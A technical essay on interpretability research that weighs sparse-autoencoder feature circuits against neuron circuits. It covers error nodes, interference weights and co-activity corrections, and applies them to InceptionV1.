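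The risk is greatest for later features that compare a busy region with a quiet one, such as the high-low frequency detectors.

### Sparse Feature Circuits and its error nodes

One way to handle the error is to make it a node in the circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They trained SAEs on the embeddings and, in each layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream (the running total that every layer adds to). Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its activation vector has entries.

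The circuit's nodes are the feature activities and the error vectors, each at a particular token. Splitting the model into these nodes doesn't change its output when the errors are included.

To find the important nodes, Marks and colleagues compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure $m$ is the log probability of the verb form that fits the second input minus that of the form that fits the first. A node's effect is the change in $m$ when the model processes the first input but the node takes the value $u_{\text{patch}}$ that it has on the second. Running the model once per node would take too long, so they estimated the effect with a gradient:

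$$\nabla_u m\cdot(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}}).$$

This was usually accurate but underestimated some effects in the early layers, so their experiments averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two values.

The edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $v$ is

$$\nabla_v m\;\,\nabla_u v\;\,(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}}).$$

From right to left, the factors are how much the earlier node changes, how strongly the later node responds, and how much the later node matters to the output. The middle factor is the same kind of derivative as a local edge through open and closed ReLUs. For two nodes in the residual stream of successive layers, the researchers also subtract the routes through intermediate nodes to avoid counting them twice. They then keep the nodes and edges whose effects exceed chosen thresholds.

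They tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement:

| Structure | Example input | Choice of verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do / does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

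To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value and checked how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average value. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The measurement starts at layer 2 because nodes in earlier layers often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

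With error nodes available, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But an error node is a vector with as many entries as the layer's activation vector, and it can carry any information the SAE missed. Marks and colleagues therefore say that it can't be fairly compared with a neuron, and they repeated the test with error nodes removed. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did moderate harm. Removing all error nodes, including those in the residual stream, severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, however many features it included.

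Removing only a few of the circuit's feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even when everything else was kept, including all the error nodes. The circuit's features are therefore necessary for the task, but they are not sufficient without the errors.

The circuit they examined most closely, for agreement across a relative clause, has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They interpret some features as detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promoting matching verbs. They interpret others as detecting the end of the relative clause, where the model moves the subject's number. This account is plausible, but the circuit, which is small enough to label by hand, recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

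An appendix shows how poorly explained variance predicts the damage from replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction:

| Activation vector replaced | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream, layer 1 | 85% | 0.45 |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 0.11 |
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 0.01 |

A loss increase of 0.58 cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 44%. Marks and colleagues also report this result as 95% of the loss recovered, which sounds much better because it is measured against a model with that whole activation vector set to zero.

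Each MLP or attention output is one addition to the residual stream, so errors in reconstructing it affect only part of the input to later layers. A dictionary on the whole of mixed3b in InceptionV1 is more like one on the residual stream itself, because everything the later blocks receive passes through that layer. We should therefore expect its errors to matter a lot, even at high explained variance.

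*What is the functional role of SAE errors* repeated the relative-clause experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2 2B. Removing the residual stream's error nodes again destroyed performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers brought it back completely. This suggests that the errors mattered mainly because they supplied input to those features, a connection that a diagram without error nodes would miss. The post suggests that the model may build some features over several layers, so that each layer's error contains a partly computed version of them.

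### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues studied the errors of 329 SAEs on the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. A linear map from the activation vector to the error vector explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and explained more for smaller dictionaries. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, usually with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

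*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the first figure is an average over the vector's coordinates, so it doesn't show that most of each error is predictable. Still, the errors clearly have structure. If the same holds in convolutional networks, neighbouring positions with similar activation vectors will tend to have similar errors. On an evenly textured surface, we would then expect the summed error to be closer to the 25-fold case than the fivefold one.

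Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, along with some dense structure that a small set of features can't capture. The nonlinear part may come mostly from errors the SAE introduces, such as giving features the wrong strengths. In the middle layers they studied, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a fixed sparsity. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

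Improving the encoder with a slower method of choosing feature activities reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs on the preceding components could predict up to about 10% of the total error. A circuit could use these predictions to replace a small part of each error node with edges from earlier features.

Training on narrower data may reduce the error further. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general ones on Gemma-2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Similarly, for a dog circuit in InceptionV1, a dictionary trained only on photographs of dogs might miss less of the circuit's input, but it couldn't show that a supposed dog feature also responds to cars.

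### How the choice of dictionary changes the edges

Larger dictionaries add new features and also split some existing ones into more specific features. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for dog heads, with encoder and decoder vectors both equal to $(1,0)$. The layer represents left-facing heads as $(0.8,0.6)$ and right-facing heads as $(0.8,-0.6)$. The small dictionary reconstructs both as $(0.8,0)$, so the error $(0,\pm0.6)$ contains the direction the head is facing.

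A larger dictionary might learn both directions. To respond to one head at strength 1 and the other at 0, its encoder vectors would have to be $(0.625,0.833)$ and $(0.625,-0.833)$. Now take an earlier feature for a snout pointing left, and suppose the convolution turns its decoder vector into $(0.4,0.6)$. Its weights are:

| Later feature | Encoder vector | Weight from the snout feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
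| Dog head | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| Dog head facing left | (0.625, 0.833) | 0.75 |
| Dog head facing right | (0.625, −0.833) | −0.25 |

The modest excitatory edge has become two edges, one strongly excitatory and one inhibitory. Each description is correct for its own dictionary, but only the one with two edges shows the inhibition between left and right that made the neuron circuit for dog heads interesting.

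Splitting the earlier feature, by contrast, can remove an edge from the diagram even though the network hasn't changed. If a feature active at 10% of positions splits into two that are each active at 5%, with the same strength and outgoing weight, the standard deviation of each one's contribution is 27% lower than the original's. Both might then fall below a cutoff that the original feature passed.

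As the sparsity penalty rises, more of a curve's effect would pass through Gorton's single-curve features and less through the double-curve one. But the weight $V_{ji}$ doesn't depend on how active a feature is, so the double-curve feature could keep large weights even when it is almost inactive. A diagram that ranks edges by weight alone might therefore still show it prominently.

We can't choose between dictionaries by reconstruction error alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known true features. In the conference version, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Most of the nodes in a circuit drawn between such dictionaries would be wrong.

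Even two training runs with identical settings can produce different dictionaries. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared SAEs trained from different random starting points on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries were no more similar than random ones would be. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, until the average cosine similarity between best-matched decoder vectors was 0.73. It would therefore be worth checking that an edge in InceptionV1 reappears between dictionaries trained from other starting points before trusting it.

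### Reducing or accounting for the error

The simplest remedy is to keep error nodes. In a convolutional network, we can give each later feature an error grid alongside its ordinary edges, with entries $g_j(\delta)\cdot\varepsilon(p+\delta)$ for a particular image. The grid would show where in the window the unexplained input comes from. Mazur and colleagues also start with a separate error node for each position in their image-generation model, but then add up the signed contributions. Contributions of 2 at one position and −2 at another would cancel in that sum, so the grid is worth keeping.

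Error nodes make a replacement model match the original exactly on a given input, by construction, but they don't explain anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that this match includes whatever computation the error nodes carry, so it is no evidence that the features explain the behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* goes further and argues that black-box nodes defeat the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

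A second option is to train the dictionary to reduce the effect of its errors on the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) cites Braun and colleagues (2024) as an example of training SAEs with a different objective. For an image classifier, one could penalize changes in the predicted class probabilities when the reconstruction replaces the real activation vector. The dictionary might then leave out information that the network represents but rarely uses for its predictions. It could also preserve the predictions through a different computation, a problem transcoders share.

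For circuits between neighbouring layers, a more direct target is the error after the next convolution:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{\delta}W(\delta)\,\varepsilon(p+\delta)\Big\rVert^2.$$

In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, suppose the later feature's total is the next layer's only output. A dictionary that can keep only one of the two neurons would now keep the second. It would explain only 10% of the earlier layer's variance but 92% of the variance in the later feature's total.

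We could also train the two dictionaries together and add $\mu\sum_j r_j(p)^2$ to their losses, where $\mu$ sets how strongly to penalize input that no edge accounts for. This differs from the joint training of Farnik and colleagues, which makes the edges sparse but isn't designed to reduce the missing input. The later dictionary could lower this penalty by dropping features whose input is hard to account for, so we would need to monitor its reconstruction error.

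A crosscoder that reads several layers at once might find features that the network builds gradually. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes an attempt to train one for this reason, but the attempt did not succeed. Even with a successful crosscoder, if a single feature covers two layers, the circuit diagram has no edge to show how the second layer built on the first.

Using fewer dictionaries also reduces the number of reconstruction errors. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* places SAEs only at intervals along the residual stream and learns which features to keep. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. In InceptionV1, wider spacing would make each edge cross more ReLUs and pooling steps, so a fixed weight would describe the edge's effect less accurately.

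## Weights between features that superposition creates by accident

Even if two dictionaries had no reconstruction error and contained only features that the network uses, almost all the weights between them would be nonzero. If a later feature reads the direction $g$ in the earlier layer, its weight from an earlier feature $i$ with direction $d_i$ is $g\cdot d_i$, which is zero only when the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. A layer with many more features than neurons can't keep them all perpendicular, so the later feature usually has some weight even from earlier features that are irrelevant to it. Such a weight is called an interference weight if it serves no useful function.

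### Copying one feature out of 768

Gorton's dictionary for the 5x5 branch of mixed3b has 768 features for 96 neurons. We can estimate roughly how much these features overlap by treating their decoder vectors as random unit vectors. If a later feature copies feature 1, so that $g=d_1$, its weight from feature 1 is 1 and its other 767 weights should ideally be 0. But the squared dot product of two random unit vectors in 96 dimensions averages $1/96$, so these 767 weights have a typical (root mean square) size of $1/\sqrt{96}\approx0.10$, and the largest is usually about $1/3$. Their squares sum to about $767/96\approx8$, which is eight times the square of the weight from feature 1.

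The true weight is still easy to spot in this case. Spotting true weights becomes much harder if the later feature adds up 25 earlier features, each with weight $w$. The accidental weights then have a typical size of $w\sqrt{25/96}\approx0.51w$, and about 19 of the other 743 earlier features would have a positive weight of at least $w$.

Choosing better encoder vectors can't remove the overlap. Suppose the next layer copies all 768 features with weight 1, and let $M$ be the table of weights. Everything passes through 96 neurons, so $M$ has rank at most 96. Any square matrix of rank $r$ satisfies

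$$\Big(\sum_j M_{jj}\Big)^2\le r\sum_{j,i}M_{ji}^2 .$$

The left side is $768^2$, so the squared entries sum to at least $768^2/96=6{,}144$. The true weights account for 768 of this. That leaves an average of at least 7 per later feature, not much less than the 8 we get from random directions.

Trained dictionaries differ from random ones because training can affect which features overlap and whether they point towards or away from each other, though it can't eliminate the total overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind, since it makes false activations more likely. Negative overlap lowers the later feature's total, which has no effect after a ReLU if the feature was going to be inactive anyway.

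Some overlap may be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference acts like noise when features are sparse and weakly correlated, but can reinforce the signal when they are correlated. If wheels and windows usually appear together, a wheel feature that slightly raises the reading for windows provides real evidence that windows are present. So a weight that comes from overlap is not necessarily an interference weight.

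### Why a large weight may do nothing

The network can tolerate these weights because only a few features are active at once. In the random example, if $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/96}$. This is 0.32 for ten features but 2.8 for all 767, which would obscure the true signal.

If two features never occur close together, there is almost no training pressure to reduce the weight between them, so it can be large and still have no effect on ordinary images. A small weight can matter if it recurs at every offset of a kernel and the earlier feature, perhaps a texture feature, is active throughout the window.

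### Correcting weights for co-activity

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's work on language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They mostly traced circuits on individual prompts, but they also examined the fixed weights between features, which they call virtual or global weights. For a feature in the smaller model that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights went to features with no clear relation to games.

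They tried multiplying each weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. In the notation used here, with $f_i$ for the earlier feature's activity and $f'_j$ for the later one's, the corrected weight is

$$V^{\mathrm{corr}}_{ji}=\frac{\mathbb E[f'_j f_i]}{\mathbb E[f'_j]}\,V_{ji}.$$

The fraction is the earlier feature's average activity, weighted toward inputs that strongly activate the later feature. Ameisen and colleagues call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. Sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated features from the game feature's list but kept sensible ones, such as one for ultimate frisbee.

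A made-up example shows where the correction helps and where it can mislead:

| Earlier feature | Weight | Average activity, weighted by the later feature's | Corrected weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: never active with the later feature | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| B: sometimes active with it | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| C: very active whenever the later feature is | 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 |
| D: always switches the later feature off | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

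The correction rightly removes A. But it ranks C above B, although C's weight is tiny. It also removes D, because successful inhibition prevents D's two features from being active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that many extremely small weights had large corrected values, so the correction does more than filter out interference.

Another of their remedies was to study fewer features. They kept only features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition prompts, and most of the remaining connections made sense as steps in adding two numbers.

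To check how often large weights go unused, they also sampled 1,000 features from their addition circuits and recorded which pairs were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since a connection might matter on text outside the sample.

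In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) avoid co-activity statistics because these depend on the dataset. They keep only weights that are statistical outliers, use them to guess which tokens activate a transcoder feature, and then run the model on those tokens to check. This produced confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute many of the failures to features that depend on context. Their cutoff for connections between features is three standard deviations. An outlier rule like this would also struggle in the example with 25 equal inputs, where a typical true weight is less than two standard deviations from zero.

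### Interference weights in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies interference in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition, because the right answer is known there. It treats such a network as a circuit that copies each feature to itself through a layer with fewer neurons than features. The weights from each feature to itself are useful, and the others mostly are not.

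There are two proposed definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and the ideal weight the model would learn if it could set the connections between features directly, without the narrow layer. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the model's loss. The second definition classifies each weight as a whole, while the first can count part of a useful weight as interference.

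Their first model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. When they trained it twice from different starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also generally larger, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart than in the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, where their sizes seemed to overlap.

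They reproduced this overlap by replacing the copying task with a random pattern of connections between 128 features, squeezed through 16 dimensions, but they couldn't find a version that kept all the properties they wanted when trained to convergence. They describe the note as very preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Another of their toy models shows more clearly why sorting weights by size can fail. It had two groups of 100 features, and each input activated features from only one group. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group and included very large negative values. Training had apparently put some of the strongest overlaps between features that never occur together, where they could do no harm. In a vision network, we might find large weights between features for fish and features for kitchens.

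Olah, Turner and Conerly argue that interference weights are mostly noise relative to what the model has learned, but that they are real connections and can affect its behaviour. They also mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. For an image classifier, a circuit without interference weights might describe the model's behaviour on ordinary photographs well but leave out the connections that adversarial examples exploit.

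### Measuring interference in a trained transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) applied the loss-based definition to a real but very small model. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder plus an error term. They multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights.

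They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output $j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that output. Even a large weight has almost no effect if the output is very unlikely whenever the source is active.

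The clearest example starts from the token "IN", which can occur inside capitalized words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its largest direct weight promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight is harmful, and its effectiveness is around a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights. The connection runs directly from an input token to an output token and involves no learned features, so a bad dictionary can't be the cause. The weight seems to exist because the model has to represent 4,096 tokens with vectors of 256 numbers.

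Some large weights are quite helpful, however. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text, for example, promote Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these weights down the list but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

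Across the whole model, removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by about 0.01, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness worked much better than choosing by size. But keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

They then estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% of these reduced the loss. The helpful effects in the sample summed to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones, so harmful interference doesn't seem to raise this model's loss much. The bigger problem for anyone reading its circuits is that so many weights help a little. Keeping 90% of the total helpful effect would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, or about eight million, although this estimate doesn't account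 for how weights interact when many are removed together.

The study covers a single layer with one learned dictionary, so none of its weights connect two learned features, whereas the edges of a vision circuit would. Its results still make it less likely that removing interference would leave a short list of edges. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing different nodes would help more than scoring weights better.

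Another approach is to choose the weights jointly. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a score for each component by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring ones and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. They used this method to select 1% of the weights in a Llama 3.1 chat model. Resetting those weights to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing requests. A similar search over feature-to-feature weights would account for interactions that helpfulness misses.

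One could also try to split the network's stored weights into mechanisms before projecting them between features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested whether this separates useful connections from interference in a case where the interference is known.

### Counting co-activity in a convolution

The path that Ameisen and colleagues corrected connects features at the same token, so each pair needs one co-activity statistic. In a convolution, two features may be active together only in a certain arrangement, such as windows above wheels. We therefore need a separate correction for each offset:

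$$V^{\mathrm{corr}}_{ji}(\delta)=\frac{\mathbb E_p\big[f'_j(p)\,f_i(p+\delta)\big]}{\mathbb E_p\big[f'_j(p)\big]}\,V_{ji}(\delta).$$

ImageNet probably has enough images for this. Two features that are each active at 0.1% of positions, independently of each other, would coincide at a given offset about once in a million positions. Mixed3b has a 28x28 grid, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so we would expect around a thousand coincidences.

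The correction could create convincing shapes, though. Suppose the kernel from an earlier feature to a curve feature has a weight of 0.01 at every offset. If the earlier feature responds to short pieces of curve, it will be active along an arc whenever the curve feature is active. If its average activity is 2 along the arc and 0.1 elsewhere, the corrected weights are 0.02 and 0.001. The result looks like a curve-detecting kernel, but its shape comes entirely from the images. Showing the original kernel and the co-activity grid side by side would be safer.

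Losing inhibition would also be costly, because inhibition explains much of what the early curve and dog-head circuits do. Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing a feature's activity with what it would have been without the weight. The same comparison works for a single offset:

$$\Delta f'_j(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_j(p)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s_j(p)-V_{ji}(\delta)f_i(p+\delta)\big).$$

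If the later feature's total is −0.2 and the earlier feature contributed −0.5, removing the connection would raise the total to 0.3. The comparison therefore gives −0.3, while the co-activity correction gives nothing. (Where ReLUs lie between the two dictionaries, we would recompute the total instead of subtracting the fixed contribution.)

InceptionV1's bottlenecks can also make interference worse. If feature directions are random, a later feature that copies one earlier feature through the 32 channels before mixed3b's 5x5 convolution would have accidental weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{32}\approx0.18$, even though mixed3a has 256 neurons. The bottleneck also affects expanded weights between neurons, so neuron circuits have interference too.

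### Can the shape of a kernel help?

A kernel shaped like a smooth arc can arise by accident. The later feature responds to the same few things at many positions, so the directions it reads at different offsets are usually related. If they were unrelated, accidental kernels would look like random grids, and a smooth arc would be good evidence of a useful connection.

Suppose a later curve feature uses only one earlier feature, with decoder vector $d_1$ and kernel $K(\delta)$. The simplest way to achieve this is to read $g(\delta)=K(\delta)\,d_1$ at each offset. The weight from any other feature $i$ is then

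$$V_{ji}(\delta)=K(\delta)\,(d_1\cdot d_i).$$

The accidental kernel is a scaled copy of the useful one. If the useful kernel is an arc with a largest entry of 3, an unrelated feature with an overlap of 0.2 gets a perfect arc with a largest entry of 0.6. An overlap of −0.2 gives an arc of inhibition. When the later feature has several useful inputs, each accidental kernel is a mixture of their kernels. So a neat shape can't show that an edge is useful.

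Comparing kernels may be more informative. We could list the inputs we think are useful, find the smallest vector $g(\delta)$ that reproduces their weights at each offset, and use it to predict all the other features' weights. Suppose an early curve feature for the opposite orientation has an overlap of −0.2 with $d_1$. If its kernel is $-0.2K(\delta)$, the overlap explains all the inhibition. If its kernel is $-0.8K(\delta)$, the overlap explains only a quarter of the inhibition, and the rest suggests a useful connection. The result depends on which inputs we list, and the method wouldn't identify cases where training made the overlap itself useful.

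Symmetry can also help identify accidental weights. The useful kernels of the curve detectors rotate from one detector to the next, so a family of rotated features provides something like the repeated training runs in the toy model. A connection that appears in only one orientation is more likely to be an accident. This check could miss interference if the network also arranges the feature directions in a rotating pattern, because the accidental weights could then rotate too.

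Nobody seems to have tried either check on InceptionV1. The most direct way to test whether an edge helps would be to remove its contribution to the later feature, add the resulting change along that feature's decoder vector, and run the rest of the network to see whether the classification gets worse. Testing the 50 largest kernels into one feature would take 50 extra runs through the later layers for each image, or 1,250 if we tested each kernel's 25 offsets separately.

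## Whether feature circuits are easier to understand than neuron circuits

Neuron circuits also have interference weights and ReLUs, so these problems count against feature circuits only if neurons suffer less from them. "Easier to understand" can also mean several things, and a circuit can do well on one and badly on another. At least five are measurable:

| Property | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
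| Size | How many nodes and edges the circuit needs to reach a given faithfulness |
| Clear nodes | How well a person's label for a node predicts which new images activate it |
| Predictable edges | How well a person who sees both labels and the weights predicts the effect of removing the earlier node |
| Stability | How much of the circuit reappears with other images or another training run |
| Coverage | How little of the behaviour the circuit leaves unexplained |

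For example, a diagram made mostly of error nodes could be small and faithful, but nobody could label those nodes. A diagram built from a dictionary with a separate feature for every dog breed might have clear nodes but need hundreds of them.

### From clear nodes to clear edges

The argument for features is roughly as follows. Many neurons have several meanings, and dictionary features have fewer. If two nodes each have one meaning, the weight between them does too. Only a few such weights matter to any later node, so a person can read them.

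A small made-up example shows the argument working. Three neurons feed a later neuron that detects trucks, and each of the three has two meanings:

| Earlier neuron | Responds to | Weight to the truck neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cars and cats | 0.6 |
| 2 | cars and fish | 0.8 |
| 3 | cats and fish | −0.8 |

It is hard to see from these weights what the truck neuron depends on. Suppose a dictionary has found the decoder vectors $(0.8,0.6,0)$ for cars, $(0.8,0,0.6)$ for cats and $(0,0.8,0.6)$ for fish. The weights from these features to the truck neuron are then 0.96 for cars, 0 for cats and 0.16 for fish. The car feature excites the truck neuron, and the cat feature has no effect because its contributions through neurons 1 and 3 cancel.

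The evidence that features really are clearer nodes in a convolutional network is thin, since the polysemantic neurons that Gorton split are selected examples.

The edges in a feature circuit may be hard to interpret even if the nodes are clear. The example works partly because the later node is a single neuron. If it were a dictionary feature, the ReLUs could change the sign of an edge's effect from one image to the next, which can't happen between two neurons separated by one convolution. So a feature circuit can have better labels for both nodes than a neuron circuit and still be worse for predicting whether the earlier node excites or inhibits the later one.

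A circuit has few enough edges to read only if its later nodes each depend on few of their inputs. A neuron in mixed3b has 256 possible inputs in mixed3a, or 2,048 if an eightfold dictionary replaces the neurons. If 40 of the neurons matter (16%), the feature version is shorter only if fewer than 40 of the features matter (under 2%). That could well happen, but a dictionary that splits one texture into a dozen varieties increases the number of features that matter.

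The weight of 0.16 from fish is still hard to interpret. It might do something useful, or it might exist only because the fish direction overlaps with what the truck neuron reads. A clear label helps by making the weight look odd, but an odd weight can still be useful. Real dictionaries add many such weights to every node's list, so the claim that feature circuits are easier to understand needs evidence from actual circuits.

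### A fairer baseline for neurons

The most encouraging evidence for features in vision comes from Kim and colleagues, who used what they call a residual replacement model to extract small, faithful circuits from vision transformers. These circuits do well on size and coverage, but comparing them with neuron circuits requires a neuron circuit for the same behaviour.

Marks and colleagues compared the two kinds of circuit in a language model and found that circuits of features were far smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. A transformer's MLP computes a long list of hidden activations, each with its own nonlinearity, then multiplies them by a matrix to get a shorter output vector. Earlier work treated the entries of the output vector as the neurons, while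 Arora and colleagues use the hidden activations.

If a hidden neuron has activity 1 and adds $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ to the output, a circuit of hidden neurons needs one node to include this contribution, while a circuit of output entries needs four. No nonlinearity acts on the output entries individually, so little in training encourages each entry to have its own meaning.

They tested both choices on Llama 3.1 8B with the same subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues used. For each task, they ranked nodes on 300 sentence pairs and tested circuits on 40 others. Besides faithfulness, they measured what they call completeness, the score that remains after removing only the circuit. This score should be close to zero, since otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

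Switching to hidden neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller and closed much of the gap to SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the rest by changing how they estimate each node's importance. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs (they used ten). Their method, RelP, runs the model once, holds part of each nonlinearity fixed at its value on that input (for example, $\sigma(x)$ in $x\,\sigma(x)$), and takes a single gradient. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They evaluated every circuit on the original model, so the approximation affected only which nodes they picked.

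Neuron circuits matched the SAE circuits in this comparison, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Features therefore had no clear advantage in size or coverage on these tasks. However, subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and a circuit of 200 neurons may be harder to label than one of 200 features. Arora and colleagues also give an example that is easier to read. On prompts that require working out which state a city is in before naming that state's capital, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons.

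Neither improvement would help neurons much in InceptionV1. Each of its neurons already has a ReLU, so researchers studying its circuits were using the right neurons from the start. A ReLU can be written as its input times a switch that is 0 or 1, and holding the switch fixed gives the ordinary gradient, which also defines the local edges above. RelP could therefore differ from that gradient only at the normalization steps. However, the result does mean that the large advantage Marks and colleagues found for features in a transformer is poor evidence about convolutional networks, since much of it came from a choice of baseline that doesn't arise there.

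### Dictionary features that match single neurons

If neurons are often good nodes, a dictionary might learn features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors match the input and output directions of the same neuron, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, so each counts as two candidates.

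Neuron features are a minority of each dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, their share of the dictionary rises from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and their share of all feature activity rises from 57.9% to 82.8%. For every transcoder but one, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in circuits drawn through the last third of the layers. Neuron features were rare near the input in the models where Shabalin and Piotrowski tracked them layer by layer.

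Neuron features recur across training runs much more often than other features. Among transcoders with about 32,000 features, 8,100 were neuron features, and 7,600 of these (94%) had a close match in a dictionary trained from another random starting point. Of the roughly 24,000 other features, only about 2,200 (9%) had a match. With a million features, neuron features still recurred 91% of the time and the others about 1%. A circuit built from the other features would therefore lose most of its nodes if someone retrained the dictionary, though a feature without a close match might still describe something real that the second dictionary divided differently.

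Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared replacement models, in which a sparse approximation replaces an MLP. They kept only the strongest few dozen neurons for each token and passed the result through one learned linear map. This reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to matter little to the model's behaviour. Without the linear map, the neurons did badly on both measures.

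The results on clarity are mixed. The inputs that most strongly activate a neuron were about as easy to recognize as a group as those for a transcoder feature, but neurons did noticeably worse when the test drew examples from the whole range of activity. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases, which neurons lacked. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best feature's strongest example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Interpreting feature-to-feature weights requires knowing what each feature does at every level of activity, so the results for the whole range seem more relevant than those for the strongest examples.

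The same check would be easy on an SAE for InceptionV1 and wouldn't require running the network, because the cosine similarity between a decoder vector and a single neuron is that neuron's entry divided by the vector's length. I expect the pattern across layers to be the reverse of the one in transformers, with many neuron features in mixed3b, where the neurons are clean, and fewer in mixed5b.

### Circuits that change from one input to the next

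A circuit of neurons needs no dictionary, but its members can still vary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five language models, and checked which nodes recurred. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. Each circuit contained the top 10% of nodes.

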